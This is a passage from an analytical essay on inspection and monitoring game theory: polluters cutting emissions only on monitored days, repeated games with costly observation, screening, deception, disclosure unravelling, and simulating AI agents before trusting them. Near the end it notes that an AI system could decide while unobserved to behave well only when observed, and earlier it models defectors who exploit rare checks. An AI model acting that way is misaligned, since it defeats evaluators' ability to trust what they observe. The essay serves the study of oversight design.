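Fixed dates also have an advantage when the agent being inspected can report its own failures. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the inspector gets the most compliance by inspecting at regular intervals and suspending inspections while the agent admits to being out of compliance.

Evaluators of AI companies face the same choice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares reviews at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after particular events, and at random without notice. A predictable schedule gives the developer time to select documents or influence what staff do. Reviews after particular events can respond to a change in risk, but they depend on the developer to report the event, and the developer and evaluator may disagree about whether it calls for a review. Reviews can also be combined under the proposal, such as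 regular ones as a baseline and additional ones when risks change.

### Air quality between checks

What people do between scheduled checks is usually hard to observe, because the checks are the only measurements. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data to fill this gap. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air, and counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for factories and can lose federal road funding. Many monitoring sites measure particles only every sixth day, on dates the agency publishes before the year begins. Sampling every sixth day costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling, and a fixed cycle is easier to administer than random dates.

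Zou used daily NASA satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that measured the air every sixth day. At about 10:30 each morning, the satellite measures how much sunlight particles in the air block, in squares 10 kilometres across. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Nothing else is likely to follow a six-day cycle, and there was no such gap around sites that measured every day. After a site closed, pollution no longer differed between the days it would have measured and other days.

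The response was much larger than average when more was at stake. The gap exceeded 7% in counties where the previous month's particle level had been above the annual limit, and there was almost no gap where the air had been clean. The monitors therefore understated pollution most in the counties where accurate readings were most important.

After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have taken measurements and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on monitored days, not shifting their pollution to unmonitored ones. Pollution on unmonitored days was therefore close to what it would have been with no monitoring at all.

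The satellite data don't show who cut back, but local governments seem to have helped. When they expect bad air, they issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day, which accounts for about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. This is direct evidence that governments timed warnings to monitored days, but the extra warnings are too few to explain the whole gap.

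Checking more often may help even if the dates remain public. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because it is harder to cut back twice as often. But Zou did find a gap around the every-third-day sites that were far from any daily monitor.

Checking on random dates would stop polluters from preparing, but it would not help if the party being checked could switch off the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined whether monitors stopped working on days when local governments themselves had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the US, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

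## Checking in lasting relationships

Two firms that trade every month usually have no authority to fine each other, but each can stop dealing honestly with a partner that cheats. If the trade is valuable enough, the prospect of losing it can deter cheating in place of a fine.

### How much detection cooperation needs

Suppose two traders exchange goods every month, and each can send sound or shoddy goods. Each earns R = 3 if both send sound goods and P = 1 if both send shoddy ones. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns T = 5, and the partner earns 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If they traded only once, each would earn more by cheating, whatever the other did, so both would cheat and earn 1.

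If the trade continues, each trader also cares about later months. The discount factor δ is the weight a trader gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. It can reflect impatience, the chance that the relationship will end anyway, or both. Suppose that cheating is discovered with probability d, for example because the buyer opens only some of the crates, and that both traders cheat forever after a discovery.

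Cheating gains a trader T − R this month. Getting caught costs R − P in every later month, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation therefore holds if d times this loss is at least as large as the gain, or

d ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).

| Discount factor δ | Average length of the relationship, if δ is the chance of another month | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 months | 0.05 |
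| 0.9 | 10 months | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 5 months | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 months | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 1 |

Partners who expect a long future together can check rarely. When δ is below 0.5, even certain detection does not stop the cheating.

The formula assumes that breakdown is permanent. The threat of permanent breakdown is partly believable, because a trader who expects the other to cheat does best to cheat too. But both would earn more by resuming cooperation, and the threat is weaker if they expect to do so. At δ = 0.9, the required detection rate rises from 0.11 for a permanent breakdown to 0.17 for one that lasts ten months and 0.27 for one that lasts five.

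### Punishing partners who did nothing wrong

The formula also assumes no false alarms. A 1986 example by Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin shows what happens without that assumption. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, describe a version in which two business partners share an output of either 12 or 0. The output is 12 with probability 5/6 if both work, 1/2 if only one does, and 1/6 if neither does. Working reduces a partner's payoff by 4 and shirking reduces it by 1. Each partner's average payoff is therefore 1 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one works, the average payoff is 2 for the shirker and -1 for the worker.

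The partners see the output but not each other's effort. If they always forgave a failure, each would shirk. They can deter this by both shirking for a while after a failure. At δ = 0.9, the shortest spell that works is 11 rounds, and each partner then averages about 0.49 a round. In this equilibrium nobody shirks outside these spells, so both partners know that the failure that triggers a spell was bad luck. They have to punish it anyway to keep working worthwhile.

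Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's sales. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold too much or that demand was weak. The cartel responds to low prices with a price war. No member cheats in the model, so every price war follows weak demand.

More patience doesn't solve the problem. Radner, Myerson and Maskin showed that the two partners can never average more than 1 a round between them, half of what they would earn by always working. Shirking raises the chance of failure by 1/3, so a failure has to cost each partner 3 to cancel the gain of 1 from shirking. Partners who always work still fail one time in six, which costs each of them 0.5 a round however patient they are.

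Kandori (1992) proves in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that the set of payoffs players can sustain grows when their signal improves in David Blackwell's sense, meaning that adding random noise to the new signal would reproduce the old one. If the partners could recognise half of the failures due to bad luck, such as those caused by a flood, they could forgive those and punish honest work half as often. Each could then average 0.75 a round.

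Receiving the same information later can also help. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) find in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that when players are patient and monitoring is imperfect, shortening the delay before they receive accumulated information makes cooperation harder. In the partnership example, suppose the partners learn their results only after every second round and punish only if both rounds failed. The probability of a double failure is 1/36 if both always work and 1/12 if one of them shirks once. To deter shirking, the punishment must therefore reduce each partner's payoff by 18, but partners who always work now lose an average of 0.5 every two rounds instead of every round. Each averages about 0.75 per round.

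The delay is essential to this scheme. If the partners saw a success after the first round, they would know that no punishment could follow, and both would shirk in the second. The relationship must also be worth at least 18 to each partner, which means they must expect it to last about 26 rounds or more. Longer delays would require still harsher punishments, and therefore longer relationships.

### When nobody has a reason to look

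Now suppose each partner can pay to see exactly what the other did. This should prevent false alarms, but if both partners are certain to work, neither has a reason to pay, just as the factory's inspector was tempted to skip visits. Skipping a check is also hard to punish here, because neither partner can see whether the other checked.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman solve this by having the partners sometimes deviate from the plan, so that observation can find something. They divide time into segments of K rounds. In each segment, each partner secretly picks one round in which to observe the other and two in which to do the opposite of what the plan prescribes, such as shirking when she should work. At the end of the segment, both partners simultaneously announce when they deviated, when they observed and what they saw. If the announcements conflict, both shirk forever.

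A partner who reports, without looking, that the other followed the plan will be wrong with probability 2/K. A partner who shirks in more than the two permitted rounds runs a risk of at least 1/K. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners are paying attention.

The partners must also be willing to choose their rounds at random, so each one's payoff in the next segment rises or falls by just enough to offset what she lost by looking and deviating in this one. There are two planned deviations because, with only one, a partner who saw it would know that the other had followed the plan in every other round. She could then claim to have looked in the first round, when discounting makes the loss from looking largest, and collect too much compensation.

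For example, if each look reduces a partner's payoff by 3 and a segment lasts 200 rounds, the scheme can give each partner an average of 0.92 a round, compared with at most 0.5 from watching the output alone. But guessing instead of looking saves a partner 3 and leads to a conflict only 1% of the time, so a breakdown must reduce that partner's payoff by at least 300. The relationship must therefore have an expected length of more than 300 rounds. Ben-Porath and Kahneman prove in general that sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to full efficiency, however much each look reduces their payoff, because they can look less and less often. The size of that reduction determines how patient they need to be.

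With three or more players, each has an assigned monitor. When a player's announcement conflicts with the monitor's, nobody can tell which of them lied, so both suffer. The players then change who monitors whom, so that the same pair cannot cause the next conflict.

### Cooperating without talking

The scheme relies on announcements, which are not always possible. Competition law, for instance, forbids rival firms to coordinate their prices by talking. *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2008) shows that sufficiently patient players can, without communicating, sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold them down to. Such a result is called a folk theorem, and this one again holds for any cost of observation.

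Their 2004 working paper of the same title describes how this can work. Most of the time, nobody looks, and each player cooperates but has a small chance of a minor lapse. Occasionally a public random event, such as the last digits of a stock index, is the signal for everyone to look. A player caught in a lapse may face punishment. Otherwise, another random draw picks someone to take a test in the next round. She has to choose between two ordinary moves, and the right one depends on whether a particular player lapsed, so she has to guess if she did not look.

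Nobody pays to watch the tested player's answer, but another player, the referee, gets a free, imperfect clue about it. In a later round, the referee makes one move to pass her and another to fail her, choosing partly at random so that the other players have a reason to watch the referee. Passing slightly raises her later payoffs, and failing lowers them.

Miyagawa and colleagues point out that this matters for competition laws that rely on evidence of explicit communication, since firms could in principle collude without such communication. However, firms seem unlikely to arrive at such an elaborate scheme without ever discussing it. The result also depends on the option to buy accurate information. In the model in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019), players have only private, noisy signals, and cooperation requires communication. Similarly, when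 subjects in an experiment by Fehrler and co-authors could observe each other's actions only with noise, cooperation was stable only if they could communicate before every round.

Hino (2020), in *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost*, finds a simpler arrangement for two players when checking the other's move reduces a player's payoff only slightly. After an initial round, a player in the cooperative phase always cooperates but checks only some of the time. A player who doesn't check, or who sees the other cheat, starts cheating in the next round. Neither can be sure that the other checked last time, so each has a reason to check now. Irregular checking creates this uncertainty without any planned lapses.

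### Whether people use the option

In *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games* (2018), Camera and Casari tested paid monitoring with 120 students in groups of four. In every round, the computer paired the members of each group at random and made one of each pair the seller and the other the buyer. The seller could keep a good, which gave both players 8 points, or hand it over, which gave the seller 2 and the buyer 20. After each round there was a 93% chance of another. In one version, sellers could pay 1 point to see how the buyer had behaved as a seller in recent rounds. In another, buyers could pay 1 point to record the seller's action.

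The students used both options heavily, but neither raised cooperation, and groups with the reporting option cooperated less than groups with no monitoring. Full cooperation was already an equilibrium without monitoring, because a defection could set off a chain of further defections through the group. Camera and Casari conclude that the groups' problem was settling on that equilibrium, which information about the past did not solve.

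Kamei and Nesterov, in *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, got a different result when reporting was free. Most subjects then reported what their partners had done, and they managed to cooperate. When subjects had to pay to report, they were much less willing to do so, and they cooperated less. In both experiments people kept changing partners, so the results provide little evidence about two parties who deal only with each other.

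### Trusting after a good start

Long-term partners often follow a simpler routine than these schemes. They check closely at first and less often later, much as some agencies make fewer inspections of firms with clean records. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models this routine as a way to reduce checking. The paper considers people who use chatbots, shopping assistants and other software agents, which are hard for users to see inside and may serve the seller's goals.

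In the model, 100 players play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for an average of 50 rounds. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0. A player who defects on a cooperator earns 2, while the cooperator loses 1. A player who checks what the other did loses 0.25. Players tend to copy those who do better, and occasionally try a different strategy at random.

Two of the strategies never check. One always cooperates and the other always defects. Tit-for-tat checks every round and copies the other player's last move. A trust-based cooperator starts out the same way, but once the other player's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by three, she cooperates every round but checks only 25% of the time. If she catches a defection, she goes back to tit-for-tat. A trust-based defector cooperates until the other player reaches that same margin of three, then defects.

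Two tit-for-tat players average 0.75 a round after subtracting the cost of their checks, while two trust-based cooperators average about 0.93. The trust-based cooperator was the most common strategy when a check cost up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat also did well when checks were free. Most players always defected when checks were very expensive.

The length of the relationship and the size of the stakes also affected which strategy did best. In relationships of about 20 rounds, trust did best at medium stakes. When the stakes were a tenth of the usual size, checking cost too much relative to the gains from cooperation, and constant defection was most common. When they were a thousand times larger, trust-based defectors took over, because one betrayal earned more than cooperation could in the few remaining rounds. In longer relationships, trust could remain the most common strategy even at high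 stakes.

Defectors can also exploit trust when checks are too rare. With a 25% chance of a check, a trust-based defector goes undetected for about four rounds and earns about 10 points over a 50-round relationship, compared with about 46 for each of two trust-based cooperators. With a 2% chance, the defector goes undetected for about 31 rounds and earns about 64 points, compared with 49 for each cooperator. At the default cost of a check, defecting earns more than mutual trust once checks come less often than about one round in 29.

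Adding trust-based strategies to the population usually raised cooperation, except when checking reduced payoffs only slightly and trusting players hardly ever checked. Tit-for-tat would then have limited defection with little loss of payoff, but trust-based defectors could exploit these trusting players.

Han and colleagues expect people to rely on trust more with software agents than with other people, because an agent's behaviour is harder to verify. They recommend making verification easy, either for users themselves or for expert auditors. Their model offers hypotheses about people but doesn't test them. It assumes that checks are always accurate and that defectors know exactly when a partner will stop checking every round. A real seller would have to infer this from what it knows about its customers, so a customer has good reason not to reveal when she stops checking closely.

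## Finding out whom one is dealing with

People often check a new partner closely to decide whether they can later trust that partner without checking. This approach fails against the trust-based defectors in Han and colleagues' model, who cooperate until the checks become rare. The early checks make these defectors cooperate, so the results don't show how they will act once checks are rare.

A check can screen the other party, by revealing its type, or discipline it, by making it behave better. The factory's inspector already knew what the factory stood to gain from dumping, so the inspector needed only to discipline it. Someone who doesn't know the other party's type may want to do both, but the two conflict, because discipline makes honest and dishonest people behave alike, and a test can tell them apart only if they behave differently in it.

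Suppose a shop owner thinks that a new cashier is as likely to be dishonest as honest. She leaves a banknote on the floor to see whether the cashier hands it in. Honest cashiers always do, while dishonest ones keep it 30% of the time. Out of 100 such cashiers, all 50 honest ones and 35 of the 50 dishonest ones would pass, so a pass lowers the chance that this one is dishonest from 50% to 41%. If dishonest cashiers always suspected a test and handed the note in, the chance would stay at 50% however many tests the cashier passed.

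| How often a dishonest cashier slips | Chance of dishonesty after one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 50% |
| 10% of tests | 47% | 37% |
| 30% of tests | 41% | 14% |
| 60% of tests | 29% | 1% |

A harsher penalty for failing makes the test less informative. Suppose the owner starts calling the police instead of giving a warning, and dishonest cashiers respond by keeping one note in ten instead of three. The chance that a cashier who passes five tests is dishonest then rises from 14% to 37%.

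How much this matters depends on what the cashier will do next. If a camera will always cover the till, the owner doesn't need to know whether the cashier is honest. But suppose the cashier will later run a branch alone, where a dishonest one would steal 10,000. With a visible camera during the trial month, nobody steals, and the owner later loses 5,000 on average. With a hidden camera, a dishonest cashier steals 100 in the trial month, so the owner loses 50 on average but learns whom not to promote. The same choice arises with an AI system that will later work unsupervised.

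### Whether people see what a test could tell them

Arrieta and Bakhtin (2024), in *To Screen or Not to Screen*, give the example of a prison that strictly enforces its rules. This may reduce violence, but because every inmate obeys, their behaviour does not show who would obey the law after early release. Arrieta and Bakhtin ran an online hiring experiment with 982 participants in the United States to test whether people notice this loss of information.

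Each participant had to hire one of two computers, one good and one bad, without being told which was which. The participant first chose a trial task for both computers. In the opening round, one task earned the participant 5 cents from each computer. The other earned 5 cents from the good computer and nothing from the bad one, which revealed which was which. The participant then hired one computer for a bigger job, worth $4.30 if the computer was good and 5 cents if it was bad. A participant who chose the revealing task gave up 5 cents but could be sure of a total of $4.35. One who chose the other task had to guess which computer to hire, for a total of either $4.40 or $0.15.

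In that round, 68% chose the task that revealed nothing. Another group first made the hiring decision for each possible situation, and saw the total payoffs beside the two tasks. Only 18% made the same mistake, which Arrieta and Bakhtin attribute to inattention and slips. In later rounds the rates were 34% and 21%, respectively. A taste for gambling can't explain the gap, because at least 97% preferred the sure payment when offered the two sets of winnings directly.

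Two further versions tested what caused the errors. When participants knew that the revealing task would come with a plain statement of which computer was good, 44% went wrong in the first round. When they had to choose the trial task and the hiring rule together, 36% did. So some people didn't foresee that they could draw a conclusion from the trial, and some didn't think as far as the hiring decision. In later rounds, participants with either kind of help did about as well as those with full help. Without help, much of the lasting error came from people who never tried the revealing task.

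The computers could not react to being tested, so the experiment covers only the evaluator's behaviour. Real employers also have more money at stake and can ask colleagues. But the choice was much easier than most real ones, since information worth more than $2 cost only 5 cents. An employer who gives new staff only tasks they can't fail may well not notice how much useful information about them he is missing.

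### Paying to look a stranger over

People who are known to blush when they lie are easier to trust, even though blushing can embarrass them. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, used this idea to explain why a conscience might be an advantage. Guilt commits people to honesty even when they would gain by cheating, and others will deal with them if they can see that it does.

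In the example of the two traders, a pair of honest traders earn 3 each and a pair of cheats earn 1 each. When a cheat meets an honest trader, the cheat earns 5 and the honest trader earns 0. Now suppose that traders meet strangers, deal once, and are honest or dishonest by nature. An honest trader can pay 0.5 to inspect strangers, which lets her deal only with honest ones. Whichever type earns more becomes more common over time.

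If a share h of traders is honest, an honest trader earns 3h on average without looking and 2.5 if she looks, so looking is worthwhile only when h is below five sixths. Above that level, honest traders don't pay to look, cheats earn more than honest traders, and cheating spreads. Below it, honest traders look and earn 2.5, while cheats can deal only with each other and earn 1, so honesty spreads. The population settles at about 83% honest and 17% dishonest.

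This is the inspection game again, with a share of cheats in place of a rate of cheating. The factory dumped on a share c/L of days, where c was the cost of a visit and L the damage it prevented. Here the share of cheats is the cost of a look divided by the 3 that an honest trader loses when her partner cheats. Doubling the cost of a look to 1 doubles the share of cheats to a third. If the cost rose above 2, an honest trader who looked would earn less than a cheat dealing with other cheats, and honesty would die out. Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, imagines the opposite extreme, in which cheats are born with a letter D on their foreheads. Nobody honest would deal with them, and they would disappear.

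In this model, traders' habit of checking strangers determines how many strangers of each kind there are, so screening disciplines the population even though a check can't change the character of the stranger being checked.

### Faking honesty

Cheats would do even better if they could look honest. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) rejects the idea that people can reliably read one another's intentions. He says game theorists call this idea the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, and he points out that newspapers are full of reports of successful deceit.

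According to Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank replies that people rely on signs of emotion because they are hard to fake. If cheats could easily copy a sign, others would stop trusting it and the cheats would gain nothing by copying it. Collins is only partly convinced, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may instead be held back because they are found out too often, in which case much of what Frank attributes to emotion is due to reputation.

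Binmore's point about newspapers proves less than he suggests, because Frank's model also has cheats who get away with it. It is harder to say whether honesty survives when people can get better at faking it. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve along with people's preferences. In their model, greater sophistication has a cost but gives a player some chance of fooling a less sophisticated opponent about what the player wants and intends to do. They find that, in a broad class of games, the outcome with the highest total payoff is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the cost of the extra sophistication divided by its chance of fooling a naive opponent.

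For the traders, the gain from cheating an honest partner is 5 − 3 = 2. If sophistication costs 0.8 and works half the time, its effective cost is 1.6, and honest trade breaks down. If better scrutiny cuts the success rate to a quarter, the effective cost rises to 3.2 and honest trade survives. Honest people don't have to bear any cost for this to work. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows that a signal can be costless for honest senders even when interests conflict, as long as lying would be costly. A blush that comes only with a lie is an example.

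Better detection doesn't help honest players in every model. *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) studies a population of open defectors, deceitful defectors who pretend to cooperate, and cooperators who cooperate only with their own kind. The three types can displace one another in cycles, so spotting defectors more reliably sometimes doesn't help the cooperators, and a larger payoff penalty for deceiving can help the deceitful defectors. Both sides may also keep investing in detection and deceit. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* cites Frank's argument that scrutiny should increase with the harm that cheats do, and adds that skill in manipulation should increase with what cheats gain.

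Signs may be more reliable when people have little time to calculate. The research group LEVYNA reports three experiments with more than 2,200 people on costly acts that show commitment to a group. Under time pressure, expensive acts separated cooperators from selfish people more clearly.

### Tests that the other party may refuse

Traders in Frank's model inspect a stranger whether or not the stranger agrees, but many tests need the consent of the party being tested, who can refuse to open the books or let a mechanic look at the car. Refusing can itself reveal what the test would have found. Buyers in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), by the economist Paul Milgrom, expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year. Economists call the process unravelling.

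The argument rests on several premises. Each seller knows what her car is worth. A mechanic can establish its value for free, and she can't alter the report. Buyers know that she could have had the car tested. All buyers prefer a car of higher value, and every seller wants a higher price. Buyers compete, so they pay what they expect a car to be worth, and they think carefully about why a seller has shown them no report.

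Suppose the values of cars are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody shows a test report, buyers pay the average of 50. The owner of a car worth 80 can get 80 by showing a report, so everyone with a car worth more than 50 shows one. The remaining cars are worth only 25 on average, so buyers cut their offer for an untested car to 25. Now everyone with a car worth between 25 and 50 is better off showing a report, and the offer falls to 12.50. This continues until only a worthless car goes untested. Buyers never have to demand a test, because they offer as little for an untested car as for one that fails.

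If sellers have to pay for the test, the process stops early, because an owner whose car is worth only a little more than the price of an untested car won't pay to prove it.

| Cost of the test | Cars that sellers have tested | Price of an untested car | Average spending on tests per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Worth more than 10 | 5 | 4.50 |
| 10 | Worth more than 20 | 10 | 8.00 |
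| 25 | Worth more than 50 | 25 | 12.50 |
| 50 | None | 50 | 0 |

Milgrom's later article *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) examines whether sellers test too much or too little when testing is costly. In this example they test too much. Every car sells with or without a test, and the average price is 50 in every row, so testing costs the sellers as a group money and only moves income from owners of bad cars to owners of good ones.

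The process also stops when buyers can't tell whether a seller could have had the car tested. Suppose the test is free but a quarter of sellers live too far from a mechanic, and buyers don't know which ones. Owners of cars worth less than 33 can then pass as one of them by showing no test result, and a car without a result sells for 33. An owner with no mechanic nearby gets that price even for a car worth 90. If only one seller in a hundred lacked a mechanic, owners of cars worth less than about 9 would still show no result.

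Buyers may also be too trusting. If they kept paying 50 for untested cars, half the sellers would never show a report. Arrieta and Bakhtin's participants rarely misused information once they had it, but drawing an inference from a missing report takes another step of reasoning. Tastes can also differ, so that no test result is good news for everyone. In *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, Wu (2022) allows for more general preferences and finds equilibria that combine evidence with cheap talk, meaning claims that are free to make.

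### Who gains from being tested

Many everyday tests work because the person being tested wants to pass. A job applicant answers an interviewer's questions because she wants the job. A smuggler gains nothing from a customs search, so the customs service has to make searches compulsory.

People who willingly take a test may still be worse off than if the test did not exist. When the test costs 10 in the example above, 80% of sellers take it, but only the 40% whose cars are worth more than 60 do better than they would without it. The owner of a car worth 45 keeps 35 after paying for the test. She would have got 50 if no test existed, but now that other sellers can show test reports, she would get only 10 by refusing.

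The benefit is clearer when there would be no deal without a test. Suppose each car is worth only 80% as much to its owner as to a buyer. At a price of 50, owners would sell only cars worth up to 62.50 to buyers. These cars are worth 31.25 to buyers on average, so buyers would lose money, and the same happens at any other price. The market collapses, as in Akerlof's example. If a test costs 5, owners of cars worth more than 25 to buyers can gain by proving their value and selling. The owner of a car worth 80 to buyers values it at 64, so she gains 11 by selling it for 80 and paying for the test. Owners of the worst cars lose nothing. Bobble also benefits from a check when the assistant is honest, since it gets 25 if Alice checks and nothing if she walks out.

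The evaluated party must also keep part of the gain. If there were only one buyer and he could read the report before naming a price, he would offer barely more than 64 for that car. The owner would lose most of the 5 she had spent on the test, so she would not have the car tested. An evaluator who depends on cooperation therefore has a reason to commit, before the test, to giving the other party a share of the gain.

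Even a weak test can be useful if people can refuse to take it. Suppose the shop owner requires applicants for the cashier's job, which is worth 1,000 to any of them, to put down a deposit of 3,000 that they lose if they fail one banknote test. A dishonest applicant who passes 70% of the time would lose 200 on average, so only honest people apply. Without the deposit, an applicant who passed would still have a 41% chance of being dishonest. The deposit doesn't deter dishonest applicants who can behave honestly for one test or fake the result, because they expect to pass and get the job.

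## Simulating an agent before dealing with it

Someone dealing with a computer program may be able to find out directly what it will do, by running a copy of it in the situation that matters or having an expert read its code, whereas an employer can only infer from a trial what a new cashier will do later. Suppose Bobble wants to win Alice back and gives her part of the assistant's code. A programmer can now tell her with certainty, for $7,000, whether the assistant will cooperate or defect. Kovařík and colleagues use this example to work out what happens when both sides know that simulation is possible.

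The option to simulate adds a row to the trust game. If Alice simulates, she trusts an honest assistant and walks out on a dishonest one. Payoffs are again in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

### How often Alice looks

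Suppose Bobble sends a dishonest assistant with probability q. Alice earns 25 − 125q on average if she trusts blindly and 18 − 25q if she simulates, and these are equal at q = 0.07. Bobble gets 25 from an honest assistant whether or not Alice simulates. A dishonest one earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so Bobble is indifferent between sending an honest and a dishonest assistant when she trusts blindly with probability 1/6. In equilibrium, Bobble therefore sends a dishonest assistant 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly. Alice averages 16.25 and Bobble 25, whereas both got 0 without the option to simulate.

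If a thousand customers like Alice dealt with Bobble, about 833 would simulate, and 58 of them would find a dishonest assistant and leave. Of the 167 who trusted the assistant without simulating it, about 12 would lose their savings. On average, Alice gets 8.75 less than the 25 she would get by dealing with an honest company without checking it. Programmers' fees account for 5.83 of that loss, and dishonest assistants for the rest.

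The old outcome, in which Bobble always defects and Alice walks out, is still an equilibrium. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, simulating earns Alice nothing on average or loses her money, so she walks out without looking. In the base game, a defection rate of 20% was enough to keep her away, so the option to simulate removes some of the walk-out equilibria, but not this one. Bobble can't escape it just by switching to honest assistants, because Alice isn't simulating and won't notice the change.

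Alice would gain from committing to simulate, as the factory's inspector gained from announcing a visiting rate. If she committed to always simulating, Bobble would always cooperate and she would get 18. If she committed to simulating with a probability just over five sixths, Bobble would still cooperate, and she would get about 19.2 because she would sometimes avoid the fee. Without a commitment, she simulates almost exactly as often but gets 16.25. Bobble gets 25 in all three cases, so it has no reason to help her commit.

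### What happens when looking gets cheaper

Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever a player sometimes simulates and sometimes doesn't, the value of the information must equal its price. She would always buy it if it were worth more than its price, and never if it were worth less. A perfect check was worth 100q to Alice when the defection rate q was at most 0.2, so a price of 7 corresponds to a defection rate of 7%.

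| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average payoff | Bobble's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 83% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 83% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | 20% or more | Never | 0 | 0 |

A lower price makes Bobble more honest without leading Alice to simulate more often, because her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent and Bobble doesn't pay the programmer. Similarly, cheaper visits reduced dumping at the factory without changing the number of visits. Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern is general. As the price changes, the simulator's strategy stays the same and the other player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium changes abruptly. In Alice's case, that happens at 20.

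This makes a subsidy more effective than it looks. If someone paid 5 of the 7 each time Alice simulated, the subsidy would cost about 4.2 per dealing and raise her average payoff by 6.25, because she would also meet fewer dishonest assistants. Bobble has less reason to contribute. It gains by publishing enough code to bring the price of simulation below 20, but it gains nothing from lowering the price further.

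### When cheap simulation helps both sides

Simulation helps Bobble because it lets Alice see Bobble's choice before she acts, as a commitment would. If someone paid Alice more than the programmer's fee to simulate, she would always do so, and the game would become one in which Bobble moves first and Alice sees the move. When simulating costs Alice money, she in effect decides whether to buy Bobble the ability to commit, and Bobble doesn't know whether she has bought it.

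Kovařík and colleagues use this connection to define generalised trust games, in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the player who can be simulated could commit to a single action. They prove that in every such game, if the payoff deducted for simulating is small enough, there is a new equilibrium that both players prefer to all the old ones. The simulated player mostly takes the action it would have committed to and occasionally deviates, while the simulator sometimes simulates and otherwise plays the best reply to that action. The deviations become rarer as the deduction shrinks. The proof assumes that whenever two replies are equally good for the simulator, they are also equally good for the other player.

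The theorem establishes that a better equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. For example, a game with two incompatible ways to cooperate may have several equilibria with simulation. In games that are not about trust, simulation can also hurt one side or both, and Kovařík and colleagues prove that working out whether it helps is computationally hard in general. The problem is much easier when the price of simulation is low and the payoffs contain no coincidental ties, because a computer can then find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

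### The agent and whoever chose it

Alice's programmer examines the assistant, but Alice's opponent is Bobble. Each assistant in the example is either completely honest or completely dishonest. The 7% describes how Bobble chooses which kind to send, so examining one assistant's code cannot reveal it. Even if the programmer finds nothing wrong, Alice can't tell from this whether the assistant Bobble supplies next year, or an update next week, will be honest. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that Bobble might hand over fake code, or change the code after sharing it.

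The strategist behind an agent can be an AI system rather than a company. If someone asks an AI system to write a program, she may be able to test the program thoroughly without seeing the reasoning that produced it. The AI system is then in Bobble's position and the program in the assistant's. An AI system is also in Bobble's position if it can decide while unobserved how it will behave when observed.

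The defection rate can respond to checking even if nobody plans it. If customers reject assistants that fail a check, only those that pass will remain on the market, including any that pass for the wrong reasons. Alice can treat q as fixed, and take the value of simulating from the table for a lone decision-maker, only if neither a designer nor this kind of selection responds to the check.

### Agents that toss coins

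The programmer in the example can predict exactly what the assistant will do, but that may be impossible if an agent uses random numbers that nobody can reproduce. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of simulation. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the action the agent will take, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probability of each action. Against a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal chances, a player with pure-strategy simulation wins every game, but mixed-strategy simulation is useless. If the robot's owner instead picks at random from three robots, each of which always plays a different one of the three moves, both kinds of simulation reveal the chosen robot's move.

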